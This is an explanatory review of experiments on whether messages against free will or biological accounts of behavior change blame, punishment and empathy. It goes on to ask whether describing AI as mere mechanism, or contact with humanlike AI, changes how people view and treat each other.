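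Diel and colleagues had planned for an effect of only 0.138. That figure came from a project that repeated 26 online social science experiments, most of them with much larger samples. One was a 2017 study by Genschow, Rigoni and Brass of correspondence bias, people's tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. The original had 504 participants and the replication had 2,822. The replication also found that the message about free will affected how people explained others' behavior. With an effect of 0.138, though, the average person in one group scored higher than only about 55 per cent of the other.

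This is probably the best evidence that messages against free will have any downstream effect. The effect is about the size that a small change in belief could produce, and most experiments in the meta-analysis were far too small to detect it. An effect on cheating or helping could be just as small and have been missed for the same reason. But the outcome here was how people interpret someone else's behavior, which may change more readily than how they behave themselves.

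## Blame, punishment and empathy when others are seen as mechanisms

The cheating and helping experiments tested how doubting free will changes people's own behavior. Other studies have tested how the same doubt, or a biological explanation of someone's behavior, changes the way people judge and sympathize with others. The pooled experiments found only a small reduction in punishment, which could be due to chance.

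### Shorter sentences for a killer

*Free Will and Punishment* (Shariff, Greene and colleagues, 2014) tested Greene and Cohen's prediction that people who doubt free will care less about retribution but still support punishment that prevents crime.

In the first study, 244 Americans said online how much retribution and prevention should each count in punishing criminals. People one standard deviation higher in belief in free will gave retribution 0.24 standard deviations more weight, but gave prevention about the same weight as everyone else. The link with retribution fell to 0.16 after controlling for age, education, religion and politics. Social conservatism predicted support for retribution about twice as strongly as belief in free will did.

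Next, 46 students read either the Crick text or the neutral passage. In what they thought was a separate study, they then acted as jurors in the case of a man who had beaten another man to death. In the story, he would first have two years of treatment that was almost certain to stop him reoffending, and keeping him locked up afterward would not deter anyone else, so the only reason to imprison him was retribution. On average, the Crick readers recommended about five years in prison after the treatment, and the others about ten (*d* = 0.82).

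Weaker belief in free will can hardly explain an effect that large. In a separate group of 207 people, the Crick text lowered belief in free will by about 0.35 standard deviations. Even if the 0.24 link from the first study were entirely causal, support for retribution would fall by only 0.35 × 0.24, or about 0.08. The observed effect was ten times that. Either the Crick text changed something else in its readers, or chance inflated the result, since the study had only about 23 people per group.

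The third study is the most relevant to the mechanistic view of mind, because the message did not mention free will, morality or responsibility. The 88 students read popular-science articles, either about brain research in which people's actions did not match their sense of intending them, or about nuclear power and headache remedies. Those who read about the brain gave the same killer a shorter sentence (*d* = 0.45) and blamed him less (5.48 against 6.03 on a seven-point scale). Describing the brain may therefore be enough to soften judgements, without any argument that blame is unfair. But the 95 per cent interval for the sentencing effect runs from about 0.02 to 0.87, so the result is barely evidence of any effect.

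Finally, Shariff and colleagues followed students through a ten-week course. Cognitive neuroscience students chose lighter sentences by the end, with their ratings falling from 3.41 to 2.91 on the seven-point scale. Geography students also became slightly more lenient, from 3.32 to 3.08, and the two classes did not differ significantly in how much they changed (*p* = .64), so the study doesn't show that learning neuroscience made students more lenient. The neuroscience students who thought they had learned most about the brain softened the most, but their grades did not predict how much they softened. These figures come from the original article, for which the journal later published a corrigendum.

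### A general belief and a particular offender

Monroe and colleagues found that reading statements against free will did not make people steal more. They also tested whether the statements changed how people judge a thief. They told 717 participants that a worker had taken 80 cents from a stranger. About half rated how much they blamed the worker, and the rest could take away some of the worker's pay. The statements had clearly lowered agreement with "I have free will", but people who read them differed from those who did not by only 0.06 standard deviations in blame and 0.13 in punishment, and chance could explain both differences.

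Perhaps the statements were the wrong kind of message. Monroe and colleagues therefore approached 275 people at a public beach in Rhode Island and tested several short claims. Six argued against free will by appealing to genes and upbringing, brain scanning, determinism, a supercomputer, destiny or Crick. A seventh supported free will, and some people read no claim. Everyone then judged a person who had done something wrong. None of the claims changed how much they blamed the person or how wrong they thought the act was. This evidence is limited because each group had only about 34 people and nobody checked whether the claims had changed their beliefs. Even with the six groups combined, the study could reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.4 or more.

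Monroe and colleagues think such messages fail because people don't consult a theory of free will when they blame someone. Instead, people ask whether *this* person chose to do it and whether anything prevented her from choosing otherwise. To compare the effects of general beliefs about free will with those of beliefs about a particular person's choice, Monroe and colleagues had 191 students rewrite either the statements against free will or neutral ones, in what the students thought was a reading test. The students then moved to another room and watched a video in which a woman took $10 from her partner in a game. In one version, she chose the amount, and in the other, it was set by the roll of a die.

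Students gave more blame to the woman who chose than to the one who followed the die, a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, and they also punished her more, by about 0.9. The statements lowered agreement with "I have free will" from 83 to 67 out of 100, but they changed blame by only about 0.24 standard deviations and punishment by about 0.19, and both changes could be due to chance.

The comparison is lopsided because a die takes the decision away altogether, so even a committed determinist would see a difference between the two women. The study is also too small to rule out an effect of the statements on blame as large as 0.5. But it suggests why a message about all people has so little effect on how readers judge one person. Readers can accept that all behavior comes from the brain and still notice that the woman in the video wanted the money and took it.

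In a final study, 282 people read about an assault by someone whose ability to choose was intact or impaired to varying degrees. The more impaired the attacker was, the less people blamed him, and their ratings of his capacity to choose accounted for a little over half of this reduction. So people do excuse offenders when they learn that something about the individual impairs his ability to choose.

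Shariff and colleagues suggested that mechanistic descriptions of behavior might make judges and jurors more lenient. Genschow, Rigoni and colleagues tested this in *Professional judges' disbelief in free will does not decrease punishment*. They had 87 German judges read either the Crick text or the neutral passage and then recommend prison sentences in ten cases, most of them killings. The Crick readers recommended 110 months on average and the others 115, a difference that chance could easily produce.

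The title claims more than the data support. Genschow and colleagues report that the Crick text lowered the judges' belief in free will, but their score mixes free will, dualism and determinism. The judges' answers to the free-will questions alone hardly changed (3.89 against 3.98 on a seven-point scale), while their belief in dualism fell from 4.67 to 3.93, or 0.62 standard deviations. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about judges who doubt free will, but it is a fair test of judges who have become more inclined to see the mind as a mechanism, and their sentences did not become reliably milder.

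The test was also small, so the true effect could be anything from about a year more in prison to nearly two years less. The judges had on average 16 years' experience in private law and fewer than three in criminal law, so many of them rarely sentence anyone. Genschow and colleagues suggest that legal training and published sentences keep judges' decisions steady whatever they have just read. That is plausible, but the comparison with untrained people assumes that the Crick text reliably makes them more lenient, which is doubtful.

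### Character, circumstances and forgiveness

People usually explain what someone did before they blame them, and messages against free will seem to change those explanations slightly. Genschow, Rigoni and Brass (2017), in *Belief in free will affects causal attributions when judging others' behavior*, studied correspondence bias, the tendency to attribute people's actions to their character. In their first study, 210 people read a student's essay for or against prayer in schools, knowing that an instructor had told the student which side to take. Readers still assumed that the student believed what the essay said, and those who believed more in free will assumed it slightly more strongly (*r* = 0.18).

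In two experiments, Genschow and colleagues then had participants read the Crick text before explaining the behavior of characters in four short stories. Reading it reduced the bias by 0.41 standard deviations among 164 people and by 0.19 among 504. FORRT's *Belief in free will affects causal attributions when judging others' behavior* lists the much larger 2024 replication as successful. The replication's effect was about 0.14, so the estimate has shrunk with each larger sample but has not disappeared.

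Explaining people by their character leads to praise as well as blame. When Genschow and colleagues surveyed 212 people, those who believed more in free will wanted harsher punishment for bad behavior (*r* = 0.27) and more generous rewards for good behavior (*r* = 0.32). This gives some support to Smilansky's worry that people who give up free will could no longer credit a devoted mother. But the researchers again measured belief with the mixed score, and a correlation doesn't show that losing the belief would make anyone less grateful.

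The link between belief in free will and harshness also appears outside the United States. Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026), in *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, asked 8,917 people how much punishment someone deserved for ten ordinary misdeeds, such as keeping too much change or denting a parked car and driving off. Within countries, people one standard deviation higher in belief in free will gave ratings 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale, about a tenth of a standard deviation. The importance of religion to a person was a stronger predictor (0.18). Countries with stronger average belief in free will were no more supportive of the death penalty, though with only 38 countries in this comparison, Walton and colleagues could easily have missed a link.

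Wanting to punish someone may also make people believe more in free will, because it gives them a reason to think that the person acted freely. A 2014 study by Clark and colleagues argued for this. FORRT's entry on the study, *Free to punish*, lists one replication attempt, by Monroe and Ysidron in 2021, with a mixed outcome. Monroe and Ysidron did confirm that people attribute more free will to someone who behaves immorally than to someone who does not. Some of the link in the surveys could therefore come from anger that makes people insist on free will.

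Experiments on forgiveness avoid that problem, and they use wrongs that participants have actually done or suffered. Rationale's *Accepting free will doesn't exist may make us less hateful and ashamed* (2026) describes two that Walton ran with Bastian. In one, 262 people wrote about a time when someone had hurt them. Those who read arguments against free will forgave the person more and felt less hatred, but they still agreed that the person was responsible and at fault.

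The same change could also do harm. In the other experiment, 260 people wrote about a time when *they* had hurt someone, and those who read arguments against free will forgave themselves more. They too still accepted blame. But someone who feels less ashamed may have less reason to apologize, and Walton acknowledges that too much self-forgiveness could weaken the motivation to change. The comparison group in this experiment, and probably in the other, read that people do have free will, which probably inflated the effects.

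*Mere Civility, or Genuine Forgiveness?* followed 85 students who kept a diary of offenses against them for two weeks, and found a similar split in everyday life. Students who believed more in free will were more likely to decide to forgive, but they did not feel more forgiving. Those who believed more in scientific determinism felt more forgiving. If this holds up in larger samples, losing belief in free will could help people stop resenting those who wrong them, but also make them less likely to decide to treat those people well.

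Belief in free will can also lead people to blame others for things that nobody chooses. *New research reveals a subtle and dark side-effect of belief in free will* (Dolan, 2025) reports five American studies by Shahin Sharifi and Raymond Trau. In the first, 201 people read about Jimmy, a nominee for employee of the month who mentions either his girlfriend or his boyfriend. People who believed more strongly in free will thought better of the straight Jimmy, but not of the gay one. In the second, 200 people wrote about times when they had or lacked control over their lives. Writing about having control made people more willing to help the straight Jimmy and less willing to help the gay one.

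Sharifi and Trau attribute this to the belief that sexual orientation is a choice. In a survey of 297 people, believers in free will were more likely to think that people can control their orientation, and those who thought so had more negative attitudes toward homosexuality. When another group read that orientation is biological and largely unchangeable, the link between belief in free will and those attitudes weakened. Sharifi describes the effects as small to moderate. Doubting free will does not make people more tolerant in general, though. Genschow and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which weakening belief in free will increased racial prejudice.

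### When the explanation is in the brain

A biological explanation of homosexuality made people more tolerant of gay men because it implied that they had done nothing to cause their orientation. Many campaigners hoped that the same argument would help people with mental illness. If depression is a brain disorder, nobody should blame a depressed person for being weak.

*The "Side Effects" of Medicalization* (Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener, 2013), a meta-analysis of 28 experiments, found that biological and genetic explanations of psychological problems reduced blame (*g* = −0.32). They also made people more pessimistic about recovery (*g* = 0.26) and slightly more likely to see the person as dangerous (*g* = 0.20), although selective publication may explain the last result. They usually made no difference to social distance, meaning how reluctant people are to have someone as a neighbor or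 colleague. But when the same researchers pooled surveys, people who *already* held biological explanations wanted more distance. Perhaps people who are wary of the mentally ill find such explanations more convincing.

People can stop blaming a patient for her illness and at the same time expect less of her, so less blame does not always mean more sympathy. Lower expectations can also do harm if relatives, therapists or the patient herself stop trying.

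In *Effects of Biological Explanations for Mental Disorders on Clinicians' Empathy* (Lebowitz and Ahn, 2014), American mental health clinicians read descriptions of patients, with either a biological or a psychosocial explanation of their symptoms. They reported less empathy for the patients whose symptoms had a biological explanation, although one might expect such an explanation to increase empathy by making patients seem less at fault.

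This is the best evidence for the fear that mechanistic explanations make people colder, because clinicians know a lot about mental illness and have chosen to help people who suffer from it. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of biology. Psychosocial explanations often describe hardship, such as bullying or a bereavement, which invites sympathy in a way that a description of genes does not. Clinicians who read the biological explanation may therefore have had less reason for sympathy without seeing the patient as less human. Their empathy for a patient they read about also may not predict how they treat patients in person.

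In *The Double-Edged Sword* (2012), Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery tested whether biological evidence in court makes judges more lenient or, as some theorists fear, harsher. In their experiment, 181 American state trial judges read about a convicted man whom an expert had diagnosed as a psychopath, and some also read expert testimony about a biological cause of psychopathy. That testimony reduced the average sentence from 13.93 years to 12.83 and raised the share of judges who mentioned mitigating factors from 30 to 48 per cent.

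This need not conflict with the result for German judges, because the two experiments tested different things. The American judges learned about a defect in one offender, while the German judges read a theory about everybody. On Monroe and colleagues' account, only information about the offender should matter much. The results are also statistically compatible, because the German experiment was far too small to detect a reduction of about 8 per cent, as in the American one, which would be nine months on the German judges' average sentence.

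Remmel, Glenn and Cox (2019) later found no such leniency among mock jurors in *Biological Evidence Regarding Psychopathy Does Not Affect Mock Jury Sentencing*. In *Reconciling the Opposing Effects of Neurobiological Evidence on Criminal Sentencing Judgments*, by Allen and colleagues (2019), 330 people chose both a prison term and a period of involuntary hospital treatment. They chose less prison and more time in hospital for an offender with a neurological disorder than for one with an equivalent psychological disorder. The offender with the neurological disorder might therefore be confined for just as long, but with more of that time in hospital and less blame.

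### Seeing a person as a machine

Nick Haslam, who co-wrote the 2013 meta-analysis, had described the colder reaction in *Dehumanization: An Integrative Review* (2006). He distinguishes two ways of denying that people are fully human. In the first, people deny others the qualities that set humans apart from animals, such as refinement, self-restraint and moral sense, and so see them as like animals. In the second, mechanistic dehumanization, people deny others emotion, warmth, curiosity, individuality and depth, and so see them as like objects or robots. Haslam links the first to disgust and contempt, and the second to indifference.

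Researchers usually measure mechanistic dehumanization by asking participants to rate how well traits or short statements describe a person or group. Some items describe the target as warm, emotional or open-minded, and others as superficial, or as cold and mechanical like a robot. Low ratings on the first kind and high ratings on the second count as mechanistic dehumanization.

An obvious weakness of these ratings is that coldness is a bad trait, so someone who calls a burglar cold and shallow may simply dislike him. Brennan, Enock and Over (2024), in *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*, found this problem in research on the animal form of dehumanization. Earlier researchers had reported that people who denied criminals refinement, rationality and morality wanted harsher punishments for them. After six large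 studies, Brennan and colleagues concluded that harshness depends on how many bad qualities people see in criminals, not on whether they see them as less human. The same objection applies to the scales for the mechanistic form.

They also do not measure beliefs about what minds are made of. A neurologist may think that her daughter's affection is just the activity of neurons and still find the girl warm, funny and unlike anyone else. She would score as not dehumanizing her daughter at all. A warehouse manager may believe that every worker has an immortal soul and still see and treat the staff as interchangeable parts.

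The belief that every mind is a mechanism also differs from mechanistic dehumanization in whom it covers. Someone who holds the belief applies it to herself, her friends and the people she admires, so it gives her no reason by itself to rank anyone lower. In mechanistic dehumanization, the observer sees the other person as lacking something the observer has. In the clinician experiment, the biological explanation covered the patient's symptoms but not the clinician's own mind, which makes it easy to think of the patient as a faulty machine treated by a normal human being.

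There are two ways the general belief that minds are mechanisms might still lead people to see others as mere mechanisms. First, Crick's phrase "nothing but a pack of neurons" could lead readers to conclude that feelings are not real or don't matter, which goes beyond the claim that neurons produce them. Second, people may see others as machines before they see themselves that way. Haslam and colleagues reported in *More Human Than You* (2005) that people tend to attribute more of the qualities of human nature to themselves than to the average person. Someone who does this could accept that minds are mechanisms but make an exception for her own.

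Monroe and colleagues' beach study offers a hint that people do not readily take this step. Most of their participants had just read a claim against free will, yet 92 per cent of the whole sample were certain that the wrongdoer was capable of choosing, and 78 per cent were certain that he had free will. The claims made no difference to these answers. But participants were judging his guilt, and people are especially ready to see someone as a free agent when they do that. The researchers also did not ask whether he seemed warm or had any depth. To test the fear directly, researchers would need to give clinicians a brain-based account of both the patient's distress and their own concern for the patient, and see whether their empathy still fell.

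## What descriptions of AI as mere mechanism do to beliefs about human minds

The experiments discussed so far used messages about people, such as Crick's statement that his readers were packs of neurons. People now hear similar descriptions of machines, for example that a chatbot only calculates or only matches patterns. These descriptions can affect how people treat each other only if listeners draw some conclusion about human minds from them.

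### Who describes AI this way

The best-known phrase describing AI as mere mechanism is "stochastic parrots", which the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors coined in 2021 for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Bender (2024) explains in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'* that they meant these models string words together using probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". Developers train the models on text alone, and Bender thinks nobody can learn what words mean from the words alone.

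People also often describe AI as "just next-word prediction". A language model does produce text by predicting which word is likely to come next, adding one and repeating. But this description of the task leaves open what has to happen inside the model to do it well, and the word "just" adds the claim that not much does. In Simmons (2023), *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?*, the Stanford psychologist Benoît Monin observes that people respond to each advance in AI by saying "it's just mimicry and pattern matching", and points out that humans learn by imitation too.

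At least nine American state legislatures have considered or passed bills that deny AI systems consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" in state law and bar anyone from treating them as having "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". When someone asked the sponsor how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, he answered "imago dei", meaning that humans bear God's image. Missouri General Assembly's *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act* defines "emergent properties" as unprogrammed behavior that "appears to mimic human sentience", which assumes that any sign of feeling in a machine is imitation.

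These bills are partly about money. Missouri's would make the people who deploy or use an AI system responsible for the harm it does, and Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies blaming accidents on the AI. Tennessee's law, which took effect as a public act in April 2026 according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, contains nothing about consciousness and only clarifies that "person" in state law does not cover software or machines. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), its sponsors pointed to robots companies had appointed as chief executives and chatbots that had run for office.

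The phrase "mere mechanism" combines the claim that an AI system works entirely through physical parts, which hardly anyone disputes, with the claim that it has no understanding or feeling, about which researchers are less sure. The AI company Anthropic calls the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain". In April 2026 its researchers reported emotion-like structures inside the model that influence what it does, but cautioned that this does not show that the model feels anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that models represent what someone believes separately from what is true, and that these representations can help to cause the models' answers. This is hard to reconcile with the description of such models as working "without any reference to meaning", though it doesn't settle whether they feel. The median estimate among 582 AI researchers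 was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade.

The public does not wholly accept the mechanistic framing either. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) found that a majority of a representative American sample attributed at least some conscious experience to ChatGPT, though the amount could be very small, and that people who used it more attributed more. In a 2025 study by Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, 470 Americans without specialist knowledge rated language models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 to 7. Cognitive capacities averaged 4.60, emotional ones 1.75 and bodily ones 1.12. The typical participant seems to have thought that a chatbot can think to some extent but feels almost nothing.

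These ratings are not rising steadily as AI improves. On a shorter list of capacities, a new sample of 604 people in August 2025 gave lower cognitive ratings than people had given nine months earlier (5.22 against 5.58), and about the same emotional ratings.

### Two conclusions a listener could draw

Suppose a man hears on the radio that chatbots are mere mechanism. He might conclude that people must be something more. This is the contrast inference:

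1. A chatbot is wholly mechanism.
2. Nothing that is wholly mechanism understands, feels or chooses.
3. People understand, feel and choose.
4. Therefore, people are not wholly mechanism.

He might instead notice how much a chatbot can do, and draw the extension inference:

1. A chatbot is wholly mechanism.
2. A chatbot does what people do: it converses, reasons and writes.
3. Things that do the same work in the same way.
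4. Therefore, people are wholly mechanism.
5. Nothing that is wholly mechanism understands, feels or chooses.
6. Therefore, people do not understand, feel or choose.

Both arguments assume that no mechanism understands, feels or chooses. Someone who is surer that people have minds will draw the contrast and conclude that people are not wholly mechanism, while someone who is surer that people and chatbots are alike will draw the extension and conclude that people don't understand, feel or choose either. The contrast doesn't depend on the chatbot, which is only a vivid example of a mechanism that supposedly has no mind.

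A dualist can accept the whole contrast argument. She will reject the extension argument's claim that things that do the same work do it in the same way, because she thinks a soul lies behind human conversation but not behind a chatbot's.

A mechanist already believes that people are wholly mechanism, but can still think the extension argument is a bad reason to believe it, because two things can do the same thing in different ways. Birds and airplanes both fly, for example, but only birds flap their wings. A mechanist also has to reject the premise that nothing wholly mechanical understands, feels or chooses, because on the mechanistic view human brains do all three. Without that premise, the contrast argument and the last step of the extension argument both fail.

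A compatibilist rejects the same premise, but only has to reject the part about choosing. She thinks people choose freely whenever they act on their own desires without compulsion, whether or not those desires are physical. She can leave open whether a mechanism could feel, and she can even believe in souls.

The worry about society depends on people following the extension argument all the way to the conclusion that humans don't feel pain or make choices. Someone may accept that people are wholly mechanism without drawing that conclusion. Others may contrast people with AI and come to believe more firmly in the soul or in free will.

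In *LLMorphism* (2026), the psychologist Valerio Capraro uses the title word for the biased belief that human minds work like large language models, and suggests two ways it could spread. People learn what others think mostly through language, so when a machine talks like a person, they may infer that people think like the machine. AI also gives people terms for describing their own minds, such as "hallucination" for a false memory or "training data" for an upbringing. Earlier technologies, from hydraulics to the computer, have also shaped ideas of the mind.

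Capraro objects that similar output does not show that people and language models work in similar ways. People learned to talk as creatures with bodies, needs and relationships, and language models did not. This is a good objection to inferring similar workings from similar output, but it doesn't show that the workings are different. Capraro agrees that people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, and thinks the mistake is to treat these similarities as a complete account of the mind.

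Capraro fears, among other harms, that people who describe an action as output from earlier input will ask less about the person's reasons, intentions or negligence. He stresses that this is a hypothesis and that mechanistic explanations are compatible with responsibility. He also expects some people to resist the idea, including believers in a soul and people who do caring work, such as nurses and therapists. The effect of frequent AI use is less clear. It might make people more tempted to compare AI with humans, while technical knowledge might make the differences more obvious.

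### Bender's objection to the comparison

Bender calls machines mindless but objects when anyone describes people that way. After her phrase "stochastic parrot" caught on, people began to ask how she could know that she was not one herself. She decided to stop talking to anyone who would not take her humanity as a starting point.

Bender argues that comparing people to language models dehumanizes them. By her definition, dehumanizing someone means failing to see them as fully human, or acting in a way that implies they are not. Being fully human includes having all human rights, and having an inner life and point of view that count as much as anyone's. Bender thinks language models have no inner life, so equating a person with one means denying that the person has an inner life.

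Bender gives the example of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who argued that language models might form concepts without senses, as Deafblind people form concepts without sight or hearing. She says he could not show that the models were like people, and ended up demeaning Deafblind people by likening them to something obviously not human.

A mechanist can reply that how a mind works and what a person is worth are separate questions. A woman's grief for her brother hurts as much whether neurons or a soul produce it, and her friends have the same reasons to comfort her. Bender's definition does not mention what minds consist of, so someone can think everyone's inner life is brain activity and still see everyone as fully human. Capraro, who shares much of Bender's concern, also says people can hold the LLM view of the mind without contempt for anyone, and can apply it to themselves.

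This reply refutes the general claim that a mechanistic account of the mind degrades people. It does not excuse the question about the parrot, because the word "just" implies that people lack the inner life that the mechanist wants to keep. Whether the comparison is insulting depends on what the speaker thinks of the machine. Agüera y Arcas wanted to raise people's opinion of language models, but someone who is certain that language models are empty and says that a person is no different is calling the person empty.

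This creates a difficulty for Bender's own position, because the more she and others persuade the public that AI is mindless, the worse it becomes for a person to be compared with it. She answers that people differ from AI in their relationships, culture and lived experience, not in having a soul. These differences are enough to show that people are unlike language models, but not that they are unlike mechanisms in general.

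The mechanist's reply is also about what follows logically, and people's feelings may not follow logic. For example, clinicians felt less empathy for patients after reading biological explanations, though the explanations gave them no good reason to.

### Which conclusion people draw

Describing how AI works may have little effect even on beliefs about AI. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes, or none. In one video, people heard that language models generate text by predicting the next most probable word. They attributed about as much mind to language models as people who saw no video. People who saw a video that presented the models as companions attributed more, with an average rating of 2.76 across the 40 mental capacities, compared with 2.40 in the other groups.

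Emotional ratings were so low that the prediction video could hardly have reduced them, but cognitive ratings were above the middle of the scale and could have fallen much further. Many viewers may already have known about next-word prediction or seen no conflict between predicting words and thinking. The narrator also explained the technology without dismissing it, so a more scornful message might have a larger effect.

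Monin and Erik Santoro tested how news about AI affects ideas about people, in research with 5,111 participants. They listed ten attributes that people share with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten that seem distinctively human, such as having a personality, being moral and feeling love. About 800 people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human.

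Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential. Simply telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. Participants did not play down the attributes that AI shares, although Santoro and Monin had expected that too. They thought logic was as central to human nature as the control group did.

This looks more like contrast than extension, because people responded to clever machines by stressing what the machines lack. But the articles described what AI can do, not how mechanical it is. The ratings also do not show whether people thought of human minds as mechanisms, since someone can believe both that love is essential to being human and that neurons produce it.

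The contrast between humans and machines may also become harder to draw as AI acquires more of the traits people consider distinctively human. In a post for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin ask what people will do then, and whether they will eventually get used to having a great deal in common with machines. People have changed their view of what sets them apart before. Monin notes that when people compared themselves with animals, they took pride in reason and language. They now see AI as deciding by reason and humans as driven by emotion, according to *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026).

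In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) tested how people judge machines that seem to have everything people have. They showed 301 participants a picture of a pharmacy employee. One group saw a woman and read that she was human, a second saw the same picture and read that it showed an advanced humanoid robot, and a third saw a real robot called Erica. Participants rated how much consciousness and soul the employee seemed to have, from 0 to 10. The woman averaged 8.60 when described as human and 1.68 when described as a robot, close to Erica's 0.90.

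In another study, 201 people read either that an employee was human or that it was a robot "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way", even in long conversations. They rated the human 7.01 and the robot 1.72 on a combined measure of consciousness, soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning. They also rated the robot very low as a living being, which statistically accounted for much of the gap. In interviews, many people said that biology made the difference.

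De Freitas and colleagues see this as prejudice in favor of our own species. It could also be a reasoned view, since some philosophers think that only living things can be conscious, and most religions do not teach that engineers can make souls. Either way, most participants evidently rejected the inference that the extension depends on, that a robot which does what we do also works as we do. The robots were imaginary, though, and people might react differently to a robot they had known for a year.

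The main sign of movement in the other direction comes from *AI-induced dehumanization*, which reports that people who see a humanlike mind in a machine judge actual people to be somewhat less human. But those experiments concern contact with humanlike machines, and the effect arose when people saw more mind in the machine, whereas a mechanistic description encourages them to see less.

### Whether belief in free will or the soul changes

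None of these experiments measured whether descriptions of AI as mere mechanism change belief in free will or dualism. Some recent studies come close.

Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, measured belief in free will after an encounter with AI. In two experiments, 128 and 225 Italians imagined applying for a job and being assessed by a human recruiter or an AI system. In a third, 218 people had a text interview of about 40 minutes with a commercial recruiting chatbot or a human. Participants then rated statements about their own free will, such as "I actively choose what to do among the options I have", from 1 to 7.

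| Experiment | After a human recruiter | After an AI recruiter | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, 128 people | 5.51 | 4.88 | 0.6 |
| Imagined, 225 people | 5.41 | 5.12 | 0.3 |
| Real chat, 218 people | 5.31 | 4.60 | 0.6 |

These gaps are larger than the average gap of 0.18 between people who read messages against free will and people who read something neutral. But participants rated their own freedom just after a situation in which they had little control, and they felt less able to influence the interview when the recruiter was an AI. They may have been reporting that they felt powerless, without changing their minds about what human beings are. In the last experiment, Gabbiadini and colleagues excluded 62 of the 281 participants for failing the manipulation checks. If more of them came from one group than from the other, the remaining groups may have differed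 from the start.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) included the FAD-Plus determinism questions in a survey at the end of an experiment. Some of the participants had answered a chatbot's questions about how they make decisions, and the chatbot was then supposed to predict what they would choose. Being predicted by a machine differs from hearing that the machine is mindless, though it might well make someone feel that their choices are determined.

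De Freitas and colleagues came closest to testing dualism. They showed 200 people a video of a professor arguing either that the mind is wholly physical, so that a machine could have one, or that it has non-material aspects that no machine could copy. Belief that robots could eventually have conscious minds averaged 6.36 out of 10 after the physicalist video and 3.02 after the dualist one. What people hear about human minds can therefore change what they think about machines. The worry about AI depends on the opposite effect, that what people hear about machines changes what they think about human minds, and the study did not test this. Nor did it ask viewers whether they had changed their minds about their own souls.

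Capraro wrote in May 2026 that there was no direct evidence of how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has. Whether describing AI as mere mechanism changes what people believe about human minds is therefore untested.

Researchers could test whether describing AI as mere mechanism changes beliefs about human minds, using the methods they already use for messages against free will. One group would read that chatbots just predict the next word, a second would read the same text with the added claim that people are no different, and a third would read about something else. Days later, in what looked like an unrelated study, all three would fill in the Free Will Inventory. If only the second group's answers differed, the effect would come from the comparison with people, not from the description of AI.

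A single text describing AI as mere mechanism would probably have a very small effect. Genschow and colleagues found no lasting change even from a text that argued directly against free will, once participants could not connect it with the later questions, and people who hear a remark about chatbots have to work out for themselves what it means for humans. But people may hear such remarks every week for years, and no experiment has tested the effect of that repetition.

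## Whether contact with humanlike AI changes how people treat each other

Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill, who study consumers and management, tested whether a machine that seems to have feelings makes people care less about human workers. Their paper *AI-induced dehumanization* reports five preregistered online experiments, and three more in its appendix.

People who have just thought about a politician caught in a scandal trust politicians in general less, because they judge the whole group partly by that example. Kim and McGill expected something similar with machines. If a machine seems to have a humanlike mind, people may count it as an example when they judge human beings. Because they still think the machine has much less mind than a person, the example would lower their opinion of people. Psychologists call this effect assimilation.

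### Dancing robots, gift cards and donations

In the first experiment, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a humanoid robot. Half saw it dance and half saw it do parkour. Everyone then read the same description of Atlas as a search-and-rescue robot. People who saw it dance rated it as having somewhat more of a mind (3.29 versus 2.81 on a seven-point scale), though hardly anyone in either group thought it could feel.

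Participants next judged three plans a company might have for its workers: replacing their lunches with a nutrition shake, housing them in capsules the size of a single bed, and giving them wristbands that time and steer their every movement. Those who had seen the dance supported the plans more (*d* = 0.38), but both groups opposed them on average, scoring 3.04 and 2.64 on a scale with a midpoint of 4.

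The table lists this experiment and the five others that measured how people treated others or wanted to treat them.

| People | More humanlike machine | Comparison | Measure | Result (humanlike against comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | Robot dancing | Same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh plans, 1 to 7 | 3.04 against 2.64 |
| 202 | Exercise mirror that encourages its user | Same mirror, described as measuring posture | Support for harsh plans, 1 to 7 | 2.89 against 2.46 |
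| 280 | Article saying AI responds with empathy | Article saying AI cannot really feel | Chose an Amazon gift card | 65% against 52% |
| 127 | Similar article | Similar article | Chose an Amazon gift card | 93% against 74% |
| 331 | Assistant that adapts its tone to a customer's feelings | Assistant that summarizes a customer's details | Gave a bonus to a staff fund | 37% against 50% |
| 844, about half of whom saw an AI | Shopping AI with a mascot and natural conversation | Same AI with menus | Points pledged to charity, out of 5,000 | 1,318 against 1,716 |

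All participants read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, then chose a gift card for either Amazon or Costco, another retailer. Kim and McGill reasoned that someone who sees people as less human will be less bothered by how Amazon treats its staff. In the experiment with the assistant, participants could keep a 25-cent bonus or give it to a fund for the mental health of the company's customer service staff.

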